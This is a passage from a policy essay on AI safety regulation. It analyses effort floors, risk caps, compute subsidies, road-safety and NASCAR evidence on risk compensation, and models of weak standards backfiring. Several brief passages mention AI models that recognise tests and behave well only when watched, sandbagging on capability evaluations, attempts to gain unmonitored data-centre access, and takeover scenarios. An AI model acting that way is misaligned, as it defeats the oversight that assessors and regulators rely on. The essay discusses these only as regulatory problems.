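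When each hour of safety work achieves more, developers can offset the gain in two ways. They can go faster, or they can do less safety work. An effort floor blocks the second way. In the rows with a higher yield, the safety share stays at 5%, as if such a floor were already in place, so Gan's labs offset 26% to 34% of the safety gain through speed alone.

The model can't show how much the labs would cut safety without a floor, because its payoff ignores revenue from customers. A lab free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety even without a rule. The 5% baseline is therefore Gan's assumption, not a result of competition between the labs.

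The labs also speed up when the yield is lower than expected. If it is a quarter lower than Gan assumes, risk rises to 86% at unchanged speed. But an extra month now adds too little safety to be worth the wait, so the labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research and risk reaches 89%. In this model, the labs' reaction offsets part of a gain in safety but makes a loss worse.

### Why the offset is only partial

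In the two-developer race, developers offset the entire safety gain because they could raise capability without limit. In Gan's model, all labs stop at the same level of capability, so they can use a safety gain only to get there sooner, and extra computing power does little to speed them up.

Under the 25% floor, the labs put 50% more into capability research, but the takeoff shortens only from 18 months to about 16. Q ends at 1.55 in the baseline race. With the higher safety share, it would reach 2.51 at the original speed but reaches 2.20 at the faster one, so the labs lose about a third of the extra knowledge by speeding up. The shorter takeoff also reduces the time they are exposed to the state hazard, which offsets some of that loss.

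Competition also fixed the total hazard in the two-developer race. In Gan's race, competition fixes the value of one more month, but the total hazard can fall without changing that value.

How much of this applies to real companies depends on what else they could do with a safety gain. Gan's labs can't build anything beyond the finishing line, switch to a riskier design or put the same system to more dangerous uses. A company that can do those things could offset more than a third of the gain. But a lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left to serve customers. A real company needs revenue from them, so it would probably speed up less than Gan's labs do.

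The reduced risk of 53.6% is still very high. A common limit on research at the same safety share would lower it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects only modest gains from the White House accord of September 2026, which includes safety audits but does not limit speed.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

A government could also try to increase safety work by making it cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that whether cheaper computing power helps depends on how fast safety and performance grow as developers use more of it.

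In the paper, the odds of avoiding disaster are s = A × X^α × p^(−θ), where X is the computing power used for safety and p is performance. Performance is proportional to the computing power used for it, raised to the power β. If a developer increases both amounts of computing power by a factor of c, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Safety therefore improves if α is larger than θβ and gets worse if it is smaller.

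In an example where α and β are both 0.5, a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and cheaper computing power then quadruples both kinds of spending. If θ = 0.5, meaning that safety gets only a little harder as performance rises, the chance increases to 93%. It stays at 90% if θ = 1 and drops to 82% if θ = 2. Likewise, in the paper's equilibrium between two identical developers, cheaper computing power raises safety if θ is below α/β (1 in this example) and lowers it if θ is above.

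This is a problem for effort floors written as a share of computing power. Suppose a law requires a developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety, and the developer uses the rest for performance. As computing power gets cheaper, both amounts grow by the same factor, so s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), as before. If safety gets harder fast enough as performance improves, systems become more dangerous every year even though the developer fully complies. The required share would have to keep rising to hold the risk steady.

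Subsidising only one developer can work very well or badly, depending on the size of the subsidy. If one developer's computing power becomes cheap enough, its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, so the chance of disaster approaches zero. But a subsidy too small to put rivals out of the race can make things worse. The near-zero risk also depends on the winner's prize having a fixed size, because a developer that wants performance for its own sake would have a reason to keep pursuing it after its rivals had dropped out.

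If a subsidy halves the price one developer pays, the best recipient depends on how steep the safety-performance tradeoff is. When it is moderately steep, it is better to subsidise the developer that already turns computing power into performance more efficiently. This widens the gap and relieves some of the pressure on the leader, whereas helping the laggard narrows it and gives both developers more reason to cut corners on safety. When the tradeoff is very steep, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody.

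Subsidising the more careful developer is not always safer either. Suppose one developer believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival believes it is easy. If the rival is confident enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the worried developer is safer. If they disagree less, subsidising the rival can be safer. These findings all come from solving the model at many parameter values, so there could be exceptions between the values tested.

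Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that conditional subsidies are probably much better. One such subsidy is a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. If the auditors test the finished system and not the safety budget, the discount works like a risk cap that developers can decline.

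### What motorists did with safer cars

These models all assume that developers weigh danger against gain and adjust when the danger changes. Road safety provides the longest-running test of whether people do this. A law requiring seat belts in every car resembles an effort floor because it mandates safety equipment but leaves drivers free to choose how they drive.

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several such features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975) argued that drivers and the market had offset nearly all of this benefit, so that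 regulation had not reduced deaths. Peltzman's figures over time suggested that regulation had saved some lives inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Later researchers mostly found much less offsetting. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

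The disagreement lasted partly because the effect is hard to measure. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that police data cover only drivers who crashed. To test whether seat belts make people drive faster, researchers also need data on belted drivers who did not crash. Drivers in controlled tests face no real danger, so they have little to trade off. Data on whole populations avoid both problems but can answer fewer questions.

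*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) used nine years of records on all registered cars and accidents in Texas to measure the effect of driver-assistance systems. The systems lowered the risk of any accident by 11% to 14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures come from actual driving, so they already include the effects of any change in how people drove in response to the systems.

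The road evidence makes full offsetting look unlikely as a general rule, but it may be a poor guide to AI. Most motorists gain only a few minutes by driving more dangerously, so they are already close to the point where more speed is hardly worth having. Speed limits may also be part of the reason the offset is small, because they restrict how much faster people can drive. A minimum safety effort standard for AI would not be accompanied by a similar restriction unless a government also limited capability or pace.

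Safer cars protected drivers, who chose how fast to go, but some of the harm from their choices fell on pedestrians, whose deaths increased. AI developers in Gan's model have at least some reason to hold back, because a catastrophe ruins every lab. For smaller harms that fall mainly on the public, a measure that protects the developer could remove even that reason.

### Racing drivers

Racing drivers are a closer match for AI developers, because a little more speed can win them the race. Stock-car racing also makes the effect easier to measure. Russell Sobel, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), said that the sport let researchers compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

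Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of offsetting in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the pair estimated from 1972 to 1993 race and accident data that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Total injuries still fell. A separate check on five long-serving drivers also found more accidents as cars became safer.

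As a rough illustration, if a safety improvement cuts the chance of injury in each accident by 10% and drivers then have 2% more accidents, injuries fall by about 8%, so the extra accidents offset nearly a fifth of the gain. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports a later, higher estimate by Andrew Maness, who studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found up to 3.8% more recklessness for each 10% improvement in safety. By the same arithmetic, a 3.8% increase would offset about a third of the gain, close to the figures for Gan's labs. Nobody fitted Gan's model to racing data, so the match is a coincidence, but the racing estimate shows that partial offsetting of this size happens in a real contest.

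Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single NASCAR rule. Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) identifies it as the introduction of the HANS device, which protects a driver's head and neck. Using data on individual races, Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Like Peltzman's pedestrians, these people were endangered by risks that the protected drivers took.

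Formula One is a more worrying case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a complete offset. The level of offsetting therefore varies between contests, even within motor racing.

Accidents can increase while the harm they do falls, as happened in NASCAR. After its biggest star, Dale Earnhardt, died in 2001, the series cushioned its track walls and strengthened its seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reports that five years later there were more accidents but fewer injuries, and that nobody had died in competition in 3,000 crashes.

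A racing series can tolerate more crashes if drivers are rarely seriously hurt. AI developers might likewise tolerate more frequent failures because their safeguards usually contain the damage. This would lower total harm as long as the safeguards also worked in the worst cases. But developers can't test that over thousands of failures, as NASCAR did with crashes, if a single failure could be catastrophic.

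### An AI race with human players

Only one of these behavioural studies is about AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups.

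| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that players would be more careful at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, but they found no difference. They later added a 10% group, whose players chose unsafe development about eight percentage points more often than the others, so the level of risk had a small effect.

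This is very little risk compensation compared with the earlier models. A typical player in the 60% group ran a setback risk of about 33%. Cutting the maximum to 10% would have lowered that to 5.6% if players had behaved the same way, but their extra unsafe choices raised it to 6.4%, offsetting about 3% of the reduction.

The opponent's last move mattered more. In a statistical model without interactions between the factors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafe development. Players' risk tolerance, measured separately by a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

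The finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. After both players had chosen safely in the previous round, players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The experimenters planned none of these analyses in advance and caution against treating the links between rounds as causal.

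The experiment is also limited as evidence on risk compensation because each player saw only one level of risk, so nobody experienced a race becoming safer partway through. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Maheshri and Winston's objection to controlled driving tests also applies here, because people with little to lose may pay little attention to danger. A company at risk of ruin could be far more sensitive to danger, and would then have more caution to give up when safety improved.

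If AI developers behave like these players, they would offset little of what an effort floor achieves. A floor that applied to every developer might even have a benefit missing from Gan's model, in which labs choose one research share at the start and never react to each other afterwards. Each developer would see its rivals make fewer unsafe moves and so have fewer to copy. But developers could still speed up under the floor, and if they copy each other's speed as readily as these players copied unsafe choices, one company's decision to go faster could spread to the rest.

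## Caps on acceptable risk

An effort floor leaves developers free to offset a safety gain by going faster. A risk cap limits the danger itself, so in principle it leaves them nothing to offset. The argument that a cap cures risk compensation has four premises:

1. The cap binds, so developers can't respond to cheaper safety by taking more risk.
2. It covers the total risk from every system and every developer, for as long as the danger lasts.
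3. It stays where it is, or tightens, when safety gets cheaper.
4. Assessors can measure the risk well enough to tell when a developer exceeds the cap.

If all four conditions hold, cheaper safety can't raise the chance of disaster. As in the two-developer race, however, it lowers that chance only if the regulator tightens the cap.

### Caps that leave room

A cap set above the current level of risk has no effect until developers reach it. In the one-developer model with k = 0.5, the lab runs a hazard of 0.5 at S = 1, which means a 39% chance of disaster. If S doubles, the lab would raise the hazard to 0.75 without a cap. A government cap of 0.6 limits the increase, but the chance of disaster still rises from 39% to 45% while the lab complies.

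Companies can compensate until their risk reaches the cap, and the regulator may not know how far below it they are now. If they now run a risk of 0.1% a month, a cap of 1% a month lets them multiply that risk by ten.

A cap can also have no effect early in a race and start to limit developers later. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.005 to 1.2 a month, and at the higher rate disaster would be about 70% likely within a month. An industry-wide ceiling of 0.049 a month has no effect for the first 13 months, but three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

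The AI Futures Project considers this late effect an advantage over compute floors, which provide most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. It prefers to slow down late, when speed is most dangerous and stronger AI can help with safety research.

Weak enforcement can also stop a strict cap from constraining developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a US framework built around mandatory pre-release evaluations by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If cheaper safety led companies to release models more often, the same staff would have less time for each one.

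### Adding up the risk

Suppose a regulator allows each AI system a hazard of 0.01 a year, or about a 1% chance of disaster. Ten such systems together carry an annual risk of 9.5%. If a safety advance makes the limit easier to meet and developers then deploy twenty systems, the total risk rises to 18% even though every system complies.

A cap on each developer's total hazard would prevent that, but new developers may also enter as safety becomes easier to achieve, each allowed its own hazard up to the cap. Adding developers can raise total risk even without a safety advance. When Gan holds the hazard of each lab's research constant and increases the number of labs from one to five, total risk rises with each added lab.

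Risk also accumulates over time. The AI Futures Project's example cap is 1% a month for each company. If three companies each run the full 1%, their total risk reaches 40% in about 17 months. If the cap slows them down so that the dangerous period lasts 30 months, the total rises to almost 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a cap of about 0.57% a month for each company.

Gan makes the same point about the ceiling in his scenario, which guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe over 30 months stays below 77%, no better than the 75% he assumes for an unregulated race. The actual risk can be far lower, because a lab may spend most of those months well under the ceiling. If Gan's lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops at the usual pace, the risk is 2% when safety research is as productive as he assumes, and 8% when it is only just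 productive enough for the plan to stay within the ceiling.

But a monthly ceiling can also increase risk. Gan tested one under ten assumptions about how safety research works, and its effect ranged from lowering the chance of catastrophe by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. The ceiling holds labs back late in development, when operating the current system is already dangerous. The delay helps if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, which the AI Futures Project expects. If it doesn't, labs spend extra months exposed to that danger without learning enough to make up for it.

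A budget for the whole period would limit total risk directly, as Gan notes. The regulator would have to divide it among the companies in advance, because a shared budget would give each one a reason to use it up before the others did.

### When the regulator compensates

A cap that binds and covers everything still has to stay put, and a regulator has some of the same reasons as a developer to accept more risk when safety gets cheaper. Suppose a regulator chooses the total hazard H that it will permit. Developers then build up to a total capability of H × S. Let B be the value of everything a disaster would destroy, and v the value of one unit of capability. A regulator who weighs the two maximises

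e^(−H) × (B + HSv).

This is the one-developer formula again, with C = H × S and k = B/v, so the regulator's best choice is

H = 1 − B/(Sv).

A higher S brings H closer to 1. With B/v = 0.5, the regulator accepts a hazard of 0.5 at S = 1 and 0.75 at S = 2, so the accepted risk rises from 39% to 53%. Risk compensation therefore persists when a government makes the decision instead of a company.

The table compares this regulator with one that never changes its cap and one that holds total capability at 0.5. All three start from the same risk.

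| Safety progress S | Risk if the regulator weighs benefits | Risk under a fixed cap | Risk if total capability stays at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 58% | 39% | 12% |
| 8 | 61% | 39% | 6% |

As S grows, the first column approaches 63%, the risk in the two-developer race with no rule. The cap binds at every value of S, but the regulator raises it with S.

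A regulator that cares more about what is at stake starts accepting risk at a higher S, but the risk it accepts still rises with S. If B/v is 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator permits nothing until S passes 5. It then accepts a 39% risk at S = 10 and 53% at S = 20.

Diminishing returns to capability do more to limit the risk a regulator accepts. Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of capability, so the regulator maximises e^(−H) × (B + v ln(1 + HS)). With B/v = 0.5, the accepted risk rises from 26% at S = 1 to 34% at S = 2, peaks at about 35%, then slowly declines to 27% by S = 32. A regulator who thinks society will soon have most of what it wants from AI will therefore eventually use safety gains to reduce the accepted risk.

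Loosening the cap is easy to defend politically because more capable AI could bring new medicines and faster growth, and after a safety advance the country can have more of both at the same risk. At S = 2, the regulator that holds capability at 0.5 gets an expected value about 18% lower, on the first regulator's own measure, than the one that loosens the cap.

The case for holding capability fixed starts with consent. People who live with today's systems have in some sense accepted today's risk, though most had no say in it. They might reasonably want a safety advance to reduce that risk before it is used to make AI more powerful. Some may also reject the formula itself, which trades everyone's survival against better technology at a fixed rate.

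A regulator could also split the gain between lower risk and greater capability. If it cuts the permitted hazard by about 30% whenever S doubles, going from S = 1 to S = 2 lowers the risk from 39% to 30% and still lets total capability rise by 41%. A rule like this, written in advance, would be easier to defend than a new decision after each breakthrough.

Older industries have rules that tighten in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the principle that operators must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". When safety measures get cheaper, more of them become practicable, so the same rule requires a lower level of risk. European transport regulation has a comparable principle that a new system may add no more risk than the best existing one.

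Many AI companies judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let total risk climb unnoticed. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though no single release looks alarming.

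One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. Under that wording, a dangerous ability may no longer count toward a threshold once a rival's model has it too.

A regulator may also loosen a cap because complying with it would take too long. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if the lab had learned nothing about safety. The lab must halve that danger almost six times to meet the cap. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, so compliance takes at least 17 months.

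Gan sets a deadline of 30 months, which allows for 18 months of development at full speed plus a year of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling. The plan that starts with a year of safety research can meet both only if safety research is at least 69% as productive, and it leaves customers without service until month 30.

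The AI Futures Project suggests capping risk at the level the United States could achieve on its own, then relaxing the cap if China accelerates. That may be realistic, but it creates another way for risk compensation to occur. If a safety advance encourages Chinese developers to go faster, the American cap loosens in response, and both countries take more risk.

### Putting a number on danger

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on the probability of very rare disasters. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing in US aviation should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable.

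Engineers cannot check such limits just by waiting for accidents, because a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. Instead, they calculate the risk from failures they can observe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation understates the risk if the systems are not independent, for example because a single fire could disable both.

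This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US government. The study combined two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts put a probability on each branch and combine the probabilities into an overall risk.

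A risk cap for AI would need evidence from several sources. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Experts can estimate what tests don't measure, such as how many criminals would use that ability. Developers can also write a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an explicit, structured argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case doesn't have to include a probability, but a regulator would need one to enforce a numerical cap.

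For example, suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 20 times a year, and each attempt must pass three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year. If a new AI model doubles the success rates of the last two steps, the expected number rises to 0.8. But if each of the three rates could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight.

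Jackson and colleagues compare two recent proposals for AI. In one, which works much like the example, analysts choose representative attack scenarios, estimate the current risk from past incidents, and ask experts how a given benchmark score would change each step. They then simulate the scenario many times with different plausible values to get a range of expected damage.

The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a map of how causes affect one another, to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. But it can't easily represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence, and the number of probabilities required can grow exponentially as the network gets more complex.

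### Where AI risk assessment falls short

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system could fail. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that the method suits general-purpose AI poorly. People can use the same model for almost anything, and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

The available data are also weak. Benchmarks measure whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. People report incidents selectively, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As criminals start using AI for everything, researchers will lose the AI-free baseline they need to measure how much AI has added to the danger. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they need data to calibrate their judgments.

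These problems appeared in practice in 2025 and 2026. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. The thresholds don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. A cap would also require numerical risk estimates, and the AI Futures Project points out that an outside risk report by METR, which evaluates AI models, contains none.

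Forecasts of the worst outcomes differ widely. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's 75%, a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. The questions are not identical, but differences in wording could not plausibly explain such a wide spread.

When assessors disagree that much, the method of combining their estimates can determine whether a company complies. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average is 3.7%, which is over a 1% cap, while the median is exactly 1%. If the company persuades the regulator to drop the most pessimistic assessor, the average falls to 0.55%.

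If assessors always report half the true hazard, developers run twice the permitted hazard, but it still doesn't rise when safety gets cheaper. A tighter cap could correct for this constant error once somebody noticed it. An error that grows as systems become more capable, or that developers can influence, would be a larger problem.

### Aiming at the test

Under a risk cap, a company profits from a lower risk estimate because it can then release a more capable system. It can lower the estimate by making the system safer or by making it look safer. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about developers gaming benchmarks and about models that recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would score well but still be dangerous in use.

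In the two-developer race, under a cap of 0.25 on each developer's hazard, each chose a capability of 0.25 at S = 1, and survival was 61%. Suppose a new training method makes models perform so well on safety tests that assessors believe S has doubled, although it has not changed. Each developer now raises its capability to 0.5. The assessors still report a hazard of 0.25 each, but the true figure is 0.5, and survival falls to 37%, the same as without a rule. A capability limit of 0.25 would have kept survival at 61%.

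Honest developers can cause a similar problem by choosing among many designs. Suppose assessors are equally likely to report the true hazard, a third of it or three times it. A design with three times the permitted hazard then passes one time in three. If a company submits five such designs and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. A regulator could reduce this effect by counting failed submissions or by setting the cap low enough to allow for it.

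The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch one kind of cheating, where a company trains a model to underperform on tests of its ability to do AI research. The auditors could train the model further on those tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use AI to search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance. But these checks mainly help measure capability. A risk estimate also depends on how the company will use the system and respond to warnings, and the company has more room to persuade auditors on those points.

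### Proposals for risk thresholds

When risk is hard to measure, a cap can serve mainly as a tripwire. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single national project set clear risk thresholds at which development must halt. Staff and leaders could both trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need a safety case before each new stage. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject key decisions. With no domestic rivals, the project would mostly avoid the problem of adding up risk across companies, although a race with foreign developers could still put pressure on the board.

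Critics of capability thresholds want to connect them to actual harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite work on numerical risk tiers and detailed scenarios, and note that a threshold is hard to justify if nobody can say what accident it prevents. But they also report doubts about whether harms such as discrimination or damage to fundamental rights can be expressed as risk levels. A single cap on catastrophic risk would not cover these harms.

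In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term and first build the ability to regulate competently. This fits the current state of risk measurement, since a government that can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 10% risk can't make much use of a 1% cap. But developers remain free to compensate in the meantime, and a regulator that waits may have to start from a much higher level of risk.

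### The AI Futures Project's safety-case regime

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made the most developed proposal in these debates for a numerical cap on catastrophic AI risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each AI company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk the company poses over a set future period. Whether the company was under the government's cap would depend on a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company.

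Assessors have to estimate risk in advance, because nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster. They would therefore judge both the company's latest model and how the whole company operates. They might ask what the company would do if a training run produced a far more capable system than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also need to be confident that managers would follow those plans under pressure.

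In the group's worked example, which Gan's scenario follows, the regime cuts the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Accumulated hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, a 63% reduction.

These figures are the group's judgments, offered "for the sake of example". The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

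The group admits that its limit of 1% a month is enormously high by the standards of other industries. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the aviation limit per flight-hour, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the group thinks companies might find 1% extremely difficult to achieve while AI is advancing so quickly.

Its main argument for a cap is that companies could meet it in whatever way works best. A company could choose a less efficient but safer design, pay for more monitoring, or withdraw a model that had tried to influence the training of its successor. None of these would count toward a compute floor. Competitors would also have a reason to adopt a safer method together, since that would lower every company's estimated risk.

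The group also lists serious weaknesses. The regime depends on accurate risk assessments, and companies would press assessors to say that their AI isn't risky. A government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute rule that applied equally to all. Because the assessments cover a short period, they might not reward research that pays off only years later. They could also miss wider effects, such as a rival stealing or copying a more capable model.

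Even the event a cap covers is hard to define, because an AI takeover would probably happen in steps. If the cap covers only the last steps, such as mass death, governments may already have lost the power to intervene by then. A cap on an earlier step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful, but that step is harder to agree on and still somewhat vague. The group therefore suggests several caps for outcomes of different severity.

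Technical change could undermine the assessments too. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario of an international agreement, researchers discover how to make models keep learning after release. Safety cases in the scenario depend on studying a model before people use it, so they would no longer hold if the model gained new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the discovery is fine, while American regulators and assessors find it alarming. A shared cap would not settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about how large the risk is.

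For these reasons, the AI Futures Project doesn't recommend starting with a risk cap, even though it considers a well-run one the best option. It warns that a badly run cap could displace rules that are harder to game. It would begin with rules that are easier to check, such as a temporary pause or limits on how companies use computing power, while assessors gained experience.

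## Standards that are too weak, too narrow or misplaced

A minimum safety standard can do harm even when every company obeys it and assessors measure everything correctly. If the standard is too low, companies may do less safety work than they would have done without it. If the danger is small, the benefits lost because of the standard can outweigh the harm it prevents. And if the standard doesn't cover some developers, it may help them win the race.

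### One product, two companies

For many AI products, one company trains a large general-purpose model and another, such as a firm that sells software to hospitals, adapts it for a particular use. Lawmakers have to decide which of them must meet the safety standard. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model that choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

The regulator first announces the minimum safety levels. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety and performance, and the specialist sees the result and can improve on it. The two companies then sell the product and share the revenue, either at a fixed rate or at one they bargained over before investing. Either company can walk away on its turn, in which case neither earns anything.

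The effect is easiest to see with performance left out. Let x be the safety level the developer reaches and y the safety level of the finished product. Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals y. The developer's work costs x² and the specialist's costs (y − x)², so each further improvement costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

developer: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)².

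Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until adding a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. It reaches that point after adding 0.25, however much the developer has already added. Any safety the developer adds therefore raises the finished product's safety by the same amount, and the developer also stops at 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

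### How a weak floor lowers safety

Now suppose the law makes the specialist responsible for ensuring that the finished product has a safety level of at least 0.38. The product already reaches 0.5 without this law, but the law lets the developer do no safety work at all. The specialist, starting from zero, would prefer to stop at 0.25, but it continues to the required 0.38 because it still earns about 0.046. The developer earns 0.19 for no work, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it leaves the work to the specialist and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

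Free-riding is worthwhile for the developer only because the legal floor guarantees that someone else will make up the shortfall. Without the floor, the specialist would stop at 0.25 and the developer would earn only 0.125.

With an equal split, a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist reduces safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing. A floor above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules.

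| Rule | Developer's safety level | Finished product's safety level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

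Bargaining over the revenue doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's numerical example, the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49, and the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer gets 88% of the revenue and its payoff roughly doubles, to 0.37. The specialist earns nothing, and safety is 0.49 instead of 0.5.

That drop is tiny, but the mechanism is general. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, there is some weak floor on the specialist that backfires. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment and that work on one goal doesn't make the other much more expensive. A floor on the developer alone never backfires.

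Cheaper safety can turn a strict floor into a weak one. Suppose the specialist has to reach 0.8, which at the original costs raises the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Then a research advance halves the cost of safety work for both companies. The product would now reach 1 without a rule, but under the floor the developer does no safety work and the specialist stops at 0.8, so the rule lowers safety by 0.2. If costs fall by 60% instead, the developer does better by contributing than by free-riding, and the product reaches 1.25, the same as without the rule. To keep the floor from lowering safety, a regulator has to raise it as safety gets cheaper, just as it would have to tighten a risk cap.

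### Why both companies can gain from a rule

In the last row of the table, the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist. Safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they would with no rule.

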